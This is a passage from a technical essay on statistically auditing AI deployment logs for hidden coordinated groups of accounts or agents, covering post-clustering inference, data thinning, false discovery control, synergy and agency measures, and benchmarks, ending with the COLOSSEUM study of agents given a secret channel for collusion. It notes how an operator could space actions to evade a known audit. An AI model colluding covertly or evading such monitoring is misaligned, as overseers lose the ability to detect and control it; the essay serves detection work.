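Many audits would compare accounts by measurements such as message length or hours of activity. Suppose 100 unrelated accounts have two measurements each, all drawn from the same bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An algorithm that has to return two clusters will split the accounts roughly in half, with the centres of the two clusters about 1.6 apart. If two groups of 50 had been chosen before anyone looked at the measurements, the probability of a distance at least that large would be about 1 in 80 trillion.

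Holding out half of the accounts for the test does not prevent a false positive. Suppose an audit clusters only 50 of the accounts, assigns each of the other 50 to the nearer centre, and tests only those. The assignment divides the second 50 along the same line as the first, so the centres of their two groups are also about 1.6 apart, and the p-value is still about 1 in 9 million. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, found this failure in 2,000 simulated data sets of pure noise.

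Their solution, a form of selective inference, is to compare the data only with other data that would have led to the same clusters. Among all such data sets, what share would have centres at least this far apart if the clusters did not really differ? To work this out, they slide the two clusters together and apart, and find the distances at which the algorithm still returns the same clusters. With two measurements per account, and if the same clusters come back at every distance above a, their p-value for an observed distance d is

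p = exp[ −(d² − a²) / (2c²) ], where c² = σ² (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measurements, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the clusters. In the example, c² is 0.04. If the algorithm returns these two clusters only when their centres are at least 1.55 apart, the p-value is 0.14 instead of 1 in 80 trillion.

Gao and colleagues prove that these p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1 when the clusters do not really differ. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends the approach to test one measurement at a time, which would help an auditor say how two clusters differ. *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) extends it to test several pairs of clusters.

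The original proof requires independent accounts, measurements that follow a bell curve, and a known σ. In *Post-clustering Inference under Dependence* (2023), González-Delgado, Deronzier and colleagues simulated data that broke the independence assumption. The test gave too many false alarms, and the problem grew worse as they added measurements. Their extension allows for dependence between accounts and between measurements, but the analyst has to know one of these two patterns to estimate the other, and nobody knows either one for a deployment log.

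### Splitting by time or by messages

An auditor can also search January's log for groups and test them on February's. This avoids the problem with holding back accounts, because the auditor doesn't use February's data to decide who belongs to which group. In the network of 1,000 unrelated accounts, the auditor would find about 166 triangles in January's log. If February's links are independent of January's, each triangle has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing again, so almost certainly none would.

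Coincidental links can also recur, however, because unrelated accounts keep their habits, such as running software on the same schedule. If each coincidental link has a 50% chance of recurring, about 21 of the 166 triangles will reappear. In the invented log, the two strangers with the same scheduling app would pass this test every month.

Splitting by time also fails for a group that is active for only a few hours. *Post-selection inference with a single realization of a network* (Ancell, Witten and Kessler, 2025) shows how to split one network into two that cover the same accounts and period. If the links are counts, such as numbers of messages, the auditor randomly assigns each message to a search network or a test network, a method called data thinning. If the counts are independent and follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of unconnected events, the two networks are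 independent. The auditor finds groups in the search network, then uses the test network to estimate how much more contact there is within those groups than between them.

Ancell and colleagues simulated 5,000 networks of 200 nodes with five communities. Confidence intervals computed from the same data used to find the communities missed the true value too often. Intervals from the split networks contained it as often as they should, even when the algorithm looked for the wrong number of communities. This was also true in simulations without any communities.

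When links are recorded only as present or absent, the method flips each pair's status with probability γ, removing some links and adding others. It then searches the altered network and corrects for the alteration in the test. This works poorly for a sparse log. A network of 10,000 accounts with a mean degree of 10 has 50,000 links and about 50 million unlinked pairs, so γ = 0.1 would leave about 45,000 real links among about 5 million false ones. A much smaller γ would preserve the groups but leave little information for the test. Ancell and colleagues' proof also assumes a dense network. An auditor using this method should therefore keep message counts where possible instead of recording only whether a link exists.

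### When records depend on each other

Message counts in a log are rarely independent. Suppose two unrelated accounts make contact once by accident, and their software turns it into a burst of ten messages. If the auditor assigns each message to one of two networks by coin toss, both networks will contain part of the burst 99.8% of the time. The test network will then seem to confirm the link, although both networks record the same accident. Assigning whole bursts would avoid this, but the auditor would first have to recognize which messages belong together.

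Biologists have the same problem when they cluster cells by gene activity. Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2024), in *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning*, applied thinning to 454 bone marrow cells of one type from one donor, where they expected no clusters. They used one part of the data to divide the cells into two clusters and the other part to compare the clusters gene by gene. The false-alarm rate was 100%. Genes that work together have related counts, and thinning each gene separately left one gene's search data related to another gene's test data. When the researchers clustered and tested each gene on its own, the rate fell to the intended 5%.

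Some versions of thinning also require the auditor to know how much the data vary within each true group, which is impossible to measure before finding the groups. The overall variation is too high an estimate if groups exist. Hivert and colleagues derive a formula for the resulting error in bell-curve data. By this formula, if the auditor overestimates the variance by half and splits the information equally, a test at the 5% level falsely divides a single group of 100 accounts about 37% of the time, and a single group of 1,000 almost always.

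### Two thousand false groups for sixteen real ones

In the earlier example with 10,000 candidates, only about one in fifty flagged groups was real. The share can be even lower in a larger log, despite valid p-values and a stricter threshold. Suppose a search returns 200,000 candidate groups, of which 20 are real agents. A test with 80% power detects 80% of real groups, so it will flag 16 of the 20. At the 1% level, it will also flag 1% of the other 199,980, or about 2,000, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged groups will be real.

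The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.01/200,000, or 0.00000005, which keeps the probability of even one false report at or below 1%. But if the auditor calculates p-values by shuffling the log B times, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so reaching the threshold takes about 20 million shuffles per group. The auditor can save time by stopping the shuffles early for groups that many shuffled logs match.

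A less strict approach is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. The most common method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor chooses a rate q and sorts the N p-values from lowest to highest. The auditor then finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most

k · q / N

and reports the k groups with the lowest p-values. With q = 0.1, about 10% of reported groups should be false on average.

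The table compares these rules for the same 200,000 candidates, assuming that the test scores follow bell curves.

| Rule | Approximate p-value needed | Real groups reported | False groups reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% level, no correction | 0.01 | 16 | 2,000 |
| False discovery rate of 50% | 0.000015 | 3 | 3 |
| False discovery rate of 10% | 0.0000005 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Bonferroni at 1% | 0.00000005 | 0.3 | 0.01 |

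Controlling the false discovery rate finds more real groups than a Bonferroni correction does, but it still misses nearly all of them, because the evidence for most real groups is no stronger than the strongest chance results among 200,000 candidates. Narrowing the search helps much more. If other information reduced the list to 2,000 candidates without losing any real groups, an auditor using a false discovery rate of 10% could report about nine real groups and one false one. This information must not come from the links under test, or the narrowing becomes part of the search.

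The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires valid p-values, so the procedure cannot correct for a test that doesn't account for how the search chose the groups. The guarantee also requires that the tests be independent or depend on each other only in certain ways. Tests of candidate groups that share accounts may not meet this condition. A version that works under any dependence divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is about 12.8 for 200,000 tests. This stricter threshold makes real groups even harder to find.

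Overlapping groups can also make the false discovery rate misleading. If a search returns 90 slightly different versions of one real group, the auditor can add ten unrelated false groups and still have a false discovery rate of 10%. The auditor should therefore merge near-duplicates before testing. The rate is also an average over all reported groups, so a customer in a weakly supported group may face a risk of false accusation much higher than 10%.

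### The choices an analyst makes along the way

The number of candidate groups counts only the algorithm's search. Analysts also search when they try different settings. Six time windows, five similarity thresholds and four definitions of a link make 120 possible analyses. If the results were independent, a log without any agents would have a 70% chance of producing at least one result significant at the 1% level. Analyses of the same log overlap, so the real chance would be lower, but it could still be far above 1%.

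An analyst can make this mistake while running only one analysis. In the invented log, linking accounts that call the same tool within a one-minute window joins the strangers D and E. Their calls were 25 and 40 seconds apart, so a 20-second window would leave them unlinked. Both windows sound reasonable. An analyst who has looked at the log may choose the one that gives more convincing groups, and the p-value will not reflect that choice.

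If the analyst can list all the settings, the null model can include them. The analyst runs all 120 analyses on every shuffled log, keeps the most striking result from each log, and compares the real log's most striking result with those. This takes 120 times as much computation as running one analysis per log, and the test still leaves out any settings the analyst would have tried only if the data had looked different.

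Registering the analysis in advance deals with those choices too. Before opening the log, the auditor writes down the definition of a link, the time window, the thresholds, the null model, the grouping method and the correction for multiple tests, and can use an older log to choose them. A regulator or outside reviewer should hold the dated plan, because an operator who read it would know how far apart to space the accounts' actions to avoid detection. The reviewer should also receive the result if the audit finds nothing, because running twenty audits and reporting only the significant one is another way of searching for a result.

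A registered plan can still contain a bad null model. The auditor will also sometimes notice a suspicious group that the plan did not cover. The auditor should investigate that group as a lead, and can then register a test of it on records from a later period.

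## Deciding whether a real group is an agent

A group can pass every statistical test and still not be an agent, because its members may be connected without pursuing anything together. They may be people asking about the same outage, customers of one reseller, or copies of a model with the same task.

If one person loses interest in the outage, nobody else asks more questions to make up for it. Copies that work separately don't make up for each other either. The reseller is a harder case, because its software may move requests from a blocked account to a working one. The accounts then adjust as a unit to keep the service running, but the customers' requests are still unrelated, and an audit would be wrong to treat them as one plan.

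### A guessing game for ten agents

Members of a team often do different things that fit together. Riedl designed a game to measure this. Each AI agent proposes a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and do not know how many others are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

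Identical agents do badly at this. Suppose ten agents face a target of 123, and each keeps halving the range of numbers it considers possible. Eventually all ten guess 12, for a total of 120, and then all ten guess 13, for 130. The group can alternate between too low and too high forever. To win, it needs, for example, seven agents to guess 12 and three to guess 13, but the agents have no way to arrange who guesses which number.

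The main experiment had 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, 200 for each of three prompts:

- **Plain:** explains the game and recommends halving the range.
- **Persona:** also gives each agent a character, with a name, a job and a personality.
- **Persona plus others:** also tells each agent to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

Riedl looked for synergy between the agents. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and someone sets each switch by tossing a coin. Seeing one switch doesn't help you guess whether the lamp is on, but seeing both lets you work it out, so the switches carry 1 bit of synergy about the lamp.

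For each pair of agents, Riedl divided the information that their present guesses give about their next guesses into four parts:

I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ; T) = Uᵢ + Uⱼ + R + S

Xᵢ and Xⱼ are two agents' current guesses, and T is the pair of their next guesses. Uᵢ and Uⱼ are the information about T available from only one agent's guess, R (redundancy) is the information available from either guess, and S (synergy) is the information available only from both guesses together. The group's score is the median S over all pairs of agents.

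Another score covers the whole group. If V is the group's present error (its total minus the target) and V′ is its next error, the score is

I(V; V′) − Σ I(Xₖ; V′)

A positive value means the group's error predicts its own future better than the agents' separate predictions added together. A negative value is hard to interpret, because the sum counts shared information once per agent. If ten agents always behave identically and each perfectly predicts a one-bit outcome, the score is 1 − 10 = −9.

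The coalition measures use three agents at a time:

I₃ = I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₖ; V′)

G₃ = I₃ − (the most that any two of the three reveal about V′)

I₃ shows how well three agents jointly predict the group's next error. G₃ is positive if all three are needed for the full prediction.

### Shuffling identities and shuffling time

Riedl compared these scores with scores from shuffled games. One shuffle exchanges the guesses among the agents within each round. Suppose one agent guesses 5, 6 and 4 in three rounds while another guesses 15, 14 and 16. After the shuffle, each has a mixture of low and high guesses, but the total in every round is still 20. If the real score is clearly higher than the shuffled ones, it depends on which agent made which guess and not only on the round totals, as it would if the agents had settled into roles.

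The other shuffle disturbs the timing, and Riedl describes it in two ways. In the main text, it keeps each agent's own pattern over time but breaks the alignment between agents. This would rule out the possibility that individual habits alone produce the score. The appendix instead describes cutting the game into short blocks of rounds and reordering the blocks for all agents together. That version keeps each round's actions together and tests whether the longer sequence matters.

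Neither shuffle rules out a common cause. All ten agents hear "too high" at the same moment and lower their guesses. Shuffling the time destroys this pattern too, so the real game can score higher than the shuffled ones without any coordination. Riedl therefore added a baseline of simple agents that each halve the range and ignore everyone else, and measured how far the real agents departed from it. An auditor would need a similar baseline for a crowd that reacts to the same news.

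Short records also make synergy look larger than it is. If each agent's guess can be high or low, a pair has four possible states in one round and four in the next. A state that occurs only once seems to predict perfectly what follows, because there is no second occurrence to contradict it. For two agents that guess at random, a standard approximation gives about 0.32 bits of apparent information after 20 round-to-round transitions, of which more than 0.1 bits would count as synergy. After 100 transitions, the apparent information falls to about 0.06 bits. Sorting guesses into three categories instead of two makes this error about seven times as large.

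Riedl used two categories in the main analysis, limited the detailed measures to pairs and triplets, and subtracted the median score of the shuffled games. About 23% of the games ended before the tenth round.

### What the prompts changed

| Result | Plain | Persona | Persona plus others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-group score above chance | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
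| Pairwise synergy, three categories, time trends removed | p = 0.0004 | p = 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | p = 0.991 |
| Pairwise synergy, three categories, compared with simple agents | p = 0.999 | p = 0.896 | p = 0.025 |
| I₃ above chance | p = 0.974 | p = 0.846 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The whole-group score was above chance under every prompt, but that strong result came from combining hundreds of groups. Only 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, when chance alone would give about 5%. An auditor usually has just one group to judge, and the data from one group would rarely have been enough to show a score above chance.

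The two rows with three categories give opposite results. When only time trends are removed, the plain and persona groups show synergy and the third condition does not. When the groups are compared with the simple agents, only the third condition shows synergy. Riedl reasonably prefers the stricter comparison, because it removes what agents would do by merely following the feedback. But a p-value of 0.025 is modest evidence after so many analyses, and an auditor who chose the other correction would have picked out the wrong groups.

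The clearest difference was in I₃. Agents' guesses jointly predicted the group's next error only when the agents were told to think about the others. G₃ was close to zero in that condition, so a third agent's guesses added little to what the best pair's already predicted. Riedl attributes this to the agents aligning with the shared feedback rather than forming separate ties with one another. These agents also developed more stable differences in how they guessed. Some of these could be differences in how fast they adjusted, which can create apparent synergy without roles, but stable differences remained after Riedl allowed for adjustment speed.

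Better coordination did not make the GPT-4.1 groups win significantly more often. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, though groups with both did better (p = 0.014). Three other large models also showed synergy. Groups of the small Llama 3.1 8B succeeded only 5.5% to 14% of the time.

The strongest evidence that the instruction changed the groups is that Riedl assigned the prompts at random, which an audit cannot do with an existing log. Riedl also knew the target and had told every agent to help the group reach it. The experiment therefore compares teams with different instructions and does not provide an error rate for distinguishing a team from a set of unrelated agents.

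### Disputes over what counts as synergy

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) argues that researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" too loosely for anyone to compare or dispute their claims. It proposes calling a system's behaviour emergent only if that behaviour carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. Under this proposal, researchers should also rule out shared cues, simple diffusion, each member's own rhythm and too little data as explanations for the result.

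This would improve many claims about AI groups, but the definition of synergy is unsettled. For two agents, researchers can measure what each reveals alone and what both reveal together. These three measurements can't determine all four unknowns, so someone has to define one of them, usually redundancy. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that some properties researchers want in such a definition are incompatible.

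For example, suppose a system releases a file only if two accounts both approve, and each approves at random half the time. Each account alone gives 0.31 bits about the outcome, and both together give 0.81 bits. The amount of synergy depends on the definition:

- If redundancy is the smaller of the two individual amounts, it is 0.31 bits and the synergy is 0.50.
- If independent accounts cannot carry redundant information, redundancy is 0 and the synergy is 0.19.
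- If synergy is the most one could reveal about the outcome while keeping each account's own choice private, it is 0.31.

All three definitions give some synergy here, but only some of the estimates would meet a threshold of 0.4 bits. Riedl used the first definition in some checks and described it as cautious. But in the equation above, more redundancy means more synergy for the same measured information, so the first definition gives a higher estimate.

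A synergy test also covers only part of what an audit has to decide. Synergy is evidence that a group's members complement each other, but an auditor can't rule out a group because it lacks synergy. Riedl and Rosas point out that perfectly synchronized copies provide only redundant information, so the 136 Moltbook names that posted the same text would show little or no synergy, although one operator probably ran them all. Finding synergy is not enough to show that a group is an agent either, since Riedl notes that it also arises in simple processes such as contagion.

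Riedl and Rosas also warn that synergy in observed data differs from synergy under intervention. They recommend that researchers who want to make a causal claim randomize something that should change the synergy, such as a prompt, or remove a component. They advise researchers to first try the calculation on simple systems with known answers, like the lamp with two switches.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

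*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents in terms of causes instead of information, roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that fits a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt if someone widened the pipe.

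Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability p and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, this is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. Experimenters can then change the ice or the cheese:

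| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

A mouse that seeks cheese switches sides when it learns of the change. A clockwork mouse that always turns right does just as well in the first row, so nobody could tell them apart from records of that row alone. An auditor needs the interventions for the same reason. If two accounts divide a job perfectly today, their operator may be coordinating them, or they may belong to strangers whose fixed schedules happen to fit.

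The experiments also separate goals from means. If the experimenters make the chance of getting the cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means of getting the cheese. If they leave the position alone and change where the cheese is, the mouse does respond, so the cheese is the goal.

The full procedure changes one relation at a time, holding the others fixed, and records which decision rules change in response. Decisions that respond to the same goal for its own sake belong to one agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the correct result under five assumptions, including that every agent always makes its best choice and that experimenters can make every change the procedure requires. Under weaker assumptions, it still finds the decisions but may also report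 false ones.

Because of one of its assumptions, the procedure merges a human and a robot into one agent when they share a goal. This matters particularly for an audit because the procedure would also merge two operators who independently want the same thing and whose actions both affect it. Kenton and colleagues hope that later versions will separate such agents.

The result also depends on what the analyst counts as part of the system. A thermostat would not adapt if someone changed the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. By this definition, the thermostat alone is therefore not an agent, but the thermostat together with its design process is. Similarly, a deployed language model has fixed weights but may adapt within a conversation when it learns that a tool now works differently. Whether that counts as a new policy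 or as the old policy responding to new information depends on how the analyst models the system.

Leaving out a variable can also change the answer. If the analyst omits the cheese from the model of the mouse, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the goal. This mistake is easy to make with logs because they usually end at the tool call. If an operator collects prices to resell them, an auditor could conclude that the accounts' goal is to open price pages.

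Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal is relative to the chosen variables. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects to the related view that agency depends on the observer's frame of reference, because that would make agency a property of the perspective and not of the system. It proposes instead that systems process information in three increasingly demanding ways, and that only the most demanding allows genuine agency. Even if this is right, any test still requires the auditor to choose which variables to record. The auditor could repeat the analysis with several reasonable sets of variables and report an agent only if most of the analyses find one.

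### Does the group act as if it shared an objective?

Economists can test whether a person's purchases fit any stable preferences without knowing what those preferences are. Suppose an account pays for web searches and code runs, and the prices change daily.

| Day | Price of a search | Price of a code run | Bought | Cost | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 search, 2 code runs | 5 | 4 |
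| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 searches, 1 code run | 5 | 4 |

On day 1, the account could have saved money by buying the day 2 combination, so it seems to prefer what it bought. On day 2, it could have saved money by buying the day 1 combination, but it didn't. If more is always better, no stable preference fits both choices.

Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, extend this idea to groups. Their main application is a radar that tracks several drones and wants to know whether they cooperate. A group is Pareto-efficient if no member can do better without another doing worse. In their model, a coordinated group chooses its actions βⁱ to maximize

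Σ μⁱ · fⁱ(βⁱ), subject to α · Σ βⁱ ≤ 1

Here fⁱ is member i's own objective and μⁱ is the weight the group gives it. The vector α describes the conditions at the time, such as the radar's signal, and works like a list of prices. The limit of 1 is a shared budget, which for the drones represents how precisely the radar can track the whole group.

The analyst records the conditions and actions over several rounds, then looks for positive numbers u and λ for each member that satisfy

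uₛ − uₜ − λₜ · αₜ · (βₛ − βₜ) ≤ 0

for every pair of rounds s and t. The numbers u rank the rounds by how well the member did, and λ converts cost into the same units. In the example with searches and code runs, the two inequalities require u₂ to be less than u₁ and u₁ to be less than u₂, so no solution exists. A computer can check this quickly for many rounds.

But each inequality contains only one member's numbers. Economists originally derived these conditions for individual buyers, so strangers who each spend their own budgets sensibly at the same prices would satisfy all of them. People who pursue their own interests in the same market can also reach an efficient outcome without coordinating. Snow and Krishnamurthy say that their method can distinguish coordination from independent policies. But the condition, as they state it, can reject erratic behaviour and not independent, sensible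 behaviour, which is how many innocent customers behave.

Their error guarantee also protects against a different mistake from the one that worries most users. With noisy measurements, even a coordinated group may violate the inequalities slightly. The detector therefore calculates the smallest allowance Φ that makes them solvable, and compares it with the allowance Ψ that noise alone might require. It rejects coordination if the probability that Ψ is at least Φ falls below a threshold γ. They prove that

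P(reject coordination, if the group is coordinated) ≤ γ

Coordination is the null hypothesis here, so a threshold of 0.05 means the detector misses at most 5% of coordinated groups that fit the model. The threshold doesn't limit how many uncoordinated groups the detector reports, so even a detector that called every group coordinated would satisfy the guarantee.

Snow and Krishnamurthy tested the detector on simulations with three members and ten rounds. It detected the coordinated groups at every noise level they tried. The comparison groups had members that acted at random, and these groups became harder to distinguish from coordinated ones as the noise increased. They did not simulate independent members with sensible goals, which would be a more useful comparison for an audit.

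### Almost any behaviour fits some goal

For any log, one can invent the goal of doing exactly what the log records. Every account and every group then pursues its goal perfectly. A report that a group's behaviour fits a shared goal is therefore uninformative unless the group could have failed the test.

The economic test can give a wrong result because it assumes that more is better and that preferences stay the same. How often this happens depends on the data. Suppose an account spends its whole budget at random, at the two sets of prices in the table. Over two days, its choices contradict each other one time in nine, so the account passes 89% of the time. Over ten days, with each set of prices on five of them, it passes about 25% of the time. If prices never change, it always passes.

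For three such accounts, the chance that all three pass is about 70% over two days and 1.5% over ten. Before interpreting a pass, an auditor should calculate this chance by running the same test on random choices under the conditions in the log. Ideally, the auditor would also run the test on unrelated accounts that act sensibly, because they are the more likely source of false reports.

Another reply is to accept only simple goals. A goal that lists every recorded action takes as long to describe as the actions, whereas "buy the cheapest ticket" may account for thousands of them. Kenton and colleagues raise two problems with a similar earlier definition of agents. When a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is already too short to compress. And a rule based only on what a system actually does can count the rock in the pipe as an agent, because the rock's behaviour fits a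 simple goal.

A group is less likely to pass a held-out prediction test by accident. The auditor infers a goal from one period, uses it to predict what the group will do under new conditions, and checks the prediction. A goal that only lists past actions can't be used this way. Snow and Krishnamurthy describe how to predict responses to a new radar signal from inferred objectives. But more than one set of objectives can fit the same data, and without the weights on the objectives, the method predicts only a range of efficient responses, which may be wide. A correct prediction also supports the inferred goal only if a simple rule, such as "the accounts will do what they did last week", would have predicted less accurately.

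Researchers have turned some of these replies into measures of goal-directedness. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) finds the most random behaviour that achieves each level of success at a given goal. The score is how much better the best-fitting of these behaviours predicts the actual choices than uniform guessing does. If a mouse has two options and always goes to the cheese, the score is 1 bit. If it goes there 75% of the time, the score is 0.19 bits, and at 50% it is 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to happen by chance. An auditor would have to check separately whether the behaviour is directed towards the goal or away from it.

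*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) instead compares how likely a policy is under two ways of generating policies:

G = P(policy, if generated for a random goal) / P(policy, if generated with less regard to goals)

A simplified example is a corridor of four squares with five doors, one at each end and one between each pair of neighbouring squares. A policy says whether to go left or right from each square, so there are 16 policies. Five of them head for a single door from every square, one policy for each door. If we pick a door at random, each of these five has a probability of 1/5, compared with 1/16 if we pick the directions by coin toss, so its G is 3.2. A policy that goes right, left, right, left has a G of 0. G avoids the invented-goal problem because it measures whether goals typically produce the behaviour, not whether some goal could. The result still depends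 on which goals the analyst considers and how likely each one is.

Behaviour can also hide a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may fail consistently because it has the goal but lacks the ability. It may also behave well temporarily because that serves some other goal. The paper therefore combines behavioural tests with an examination of the model's internal activity. Similarly, if a suspected group does not replace a blocked member, that does not prove its members are independent. The others may not have noticed the block, or may have been unable to take over.

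### What a log can supply

| Evidence | What the auditor needs | What a deployment log usually offers |
|---|---|---|
| Synergy, as Riedl measures it | Long records of each member and an outcome to predict | Actions and times, but not the group's intended outcome |
| Adaptation, as Kenton and colleagues define it | Changes in what actions achieve, which the agent can notice | Only accidental changes, such as outages and bans |
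| Efficient joint choices, as Snow and Krishnamurthy test them | Choices under varied prices or limits, and the amount of noise | Choices, and sometimes prices or usage limits |
| Goal-directedness scores | Candidate goals and the options an agent did not take | Chosen actions, but rarely the alternatives |
| Internal activity | Access to the model while it runs | Nothing |

A log alone is best suited to showing that a group is not an agent. If the group's choices contradict each other whenever conditions change, a stable shared objective explains them poorly. It is much harder to confirm from a log that a group is an agent, because independent people with sensible habits can produce the same records.

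Changes that were not made as a test, such as bans, can still give some evidence of whether accounts share an operator. If the provider bans account A and account B takes over A's unfinished tasks within minutes, the case for a common operator becomes much stronger. A rise in B's activity alone would be weaker evidence, because providers do not ban accounts at random. The busy campaign that drew attention to A may have made B busier even without the ban.

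A provider could instead introduce a small random change. Suppose it slows account A on five randomly chosen days out of ten. If B has no connection with A and one day does not affect the next, the probability that B's five busiest days are the five when A was slowed is at most 1 in 252, or about 0.4%. The auditor can calculate this without a model of working hours or news events because the provider chose the days at random.

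Even then, B's response would not prove that the accounts form one agent. If A and B are rival shops, customers who find A slow may go to B. The auditor would have to check whether B continued A's work or gained its customers. Slowing an account also harms its user, who may have done nothing wrong, so a provider could justify this experiment only for a few groups that already look suspicious.

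## Checking groups against evidence from outside the network

A network of links can show that a group is unlikely to be accidental, but it does not record who worked with whom. An auditor can test the method for finding groups on groups whose members are already known, and can compare each group it finds with payment records, messages or other facts that were not used to find it.

### Planting groups in artificial networks

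A long-standing test uses artificial networks of 128 nodes in four groups of 32, with about 16 links per node. Researchers increase the number of links between groups and see when a method fails. Maximizing modularity recovered the groups perfectly until more than six of each node's links led outside its group. In *Benchmark graphs for testing community detection algorithms*, Lancichinetti, Fortunato and Radicchi (2008) object that these networks are small, their groups are all the same size, and their nodes have nearly the same number of links.

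Their replacement, called LFR after their initials, varies both degrees and group sizes:

1. Draw each node's degree from a power law, so that most nodes have few links and a few have very many, and join the nodes at random.
2. Draw group sizes from another power law until they add up to the number of nodes.
3. Put each node in a group large enough for its links.
4. Rewire until each node has a share μ of its links outside its group.

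This test was much harder. Maximizing modularity began to fail on networks of 1,000 nodes even when μ was low, because of the resolution limit, and it did worse on networks of 5,000 nodes.

Kamiński, Pankratz and colleagues (2022) analyse a similar benchmark, ABCD, in *Modularity of the ABCD Random Graph Model with Community Structure*. ABCD randomly connects a share 1 − ξ of each node's links within its group and the remaining share ξ to nodes anywhere in the network. They prove that the planted partition's modularity approaches 1 − ξ as the network grows. If ξ is close to 0 and every node has at least 100 links, no other partition of a large network can score much higher. But if nodes can have a single link, some other partition scores substantially higher, however small ξ is. One reason is that with ξ = 0.1, about a tenth of the single-link nodes have a link that can lead anywhere in the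 network. That link usually leads to another group, and moving the node there raises the score.

The builder of such a test decides what a group looks like, and that may not match real groups. *Community detection algorithms* (2009) gives every node the same μ for simplicity, although one account in a real operation might contact all the others while they never contact each other. *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021), a textbook, points out that LFR forces degrees to follow a power law even when a researcher doesn't want that.

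The LFR benchmark also puts every node in a group, so it can't test whether a method wrongly assigns unaffiliated accounts to groups. *Artificial Benchmark for Community Detection with Outliers (ABCD+o)* (2023) adds nodes that belong to no group. *Predicting Properties of Nodes via Community-Aware Features* (2023) uses ABCD+o with 1,000 unaffiliated nodes out of 10,000, but in a deployment log nearly all accounts might be unaffiliated. *The Artificial Benchmark for Community Detection with Outliers and Overlapping Communities (ABCD+o²)* (2025) also lets a node belong to several groups, as a reseller's account might.

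Apart from the groups and degrees, the links in these benchmarks are random, so none of the benchmarks includes an app that makes strangers act in the same minute. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a method will avoid false alarms in a real log. A bad score is more informative, since a method that fails on such simple data will probably do badly on a real log too.

### Planting groups in a real log

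A stronger design would add test accounts to a real log in sets of 20. In some sets, the accounts would divide one job and take over each other's work. The other sets would be known non-groups, whose accounts would share a model, a system prompt and a schedule, but each would have its own task and no contact with the rest. The auditor would search the combined log without knowing which accounts are which. The background activity, including busy hours, outages and popular tools, would be real.

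The planted groups measure how often the audit misses an agent, and the non-groups measure how often it reports a false one. If the audit flags none of 300 non-groups, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1%, because an audit with that rate would flag none of them about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In a log with 200,000 candidate groups, a 1% rate could produce about 2,000 false reports. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 non-groups with none flagged.

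A provider could assemble non-groups from real customers, such as verified businesses in different countries that use the same software, since no provider would run six million test accounts for this. These sets must resemble real groups closely enough for the search to pick them out. Otherwise they test only the later steps of the audit.

Planted groups test an audit only against the behaviour their designers chose. If the planted accounts always act within a minute of each other, the results don't show whether the audit would detect an operator whose accounts act an hour apart. A separate team that doesn't know the audit's method could design groups with more varied behaviour. Unlike labelled social-media operations, which a platform has already caught, planted groups can include ones that existing methods would miss. The auditor shouldn't count every flagged group that wasn't planted as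 an error, because the log may also contain real agents.

### Agents with a known objective

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents on joint tasks with a known objective, such as scheduling meetings, dividing software tickets and transferring hospital patients. The agents exchange messages and then make their choices. The team's score is the sum of their individual rewards.

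An agent's regret is the reward it missed by not making its best choice, with everyone else's choices held fixed. For a suspected coalition, the researchers calculate

coalition advantage = mean regret of the other agents − mean regret of the members

If two members have regrets of 0.1 and 0.2 and three other agents have 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the advantage is 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25. A separate model, GPT-5.4, reads the messages and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

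In the main experiment, the researchers gave two agents a secret channel and compared the results with games in which everyone used one public channel. In one version, the two agents had only their normal instructions. In the other, the researchers prompted them to maximize their combined reward.

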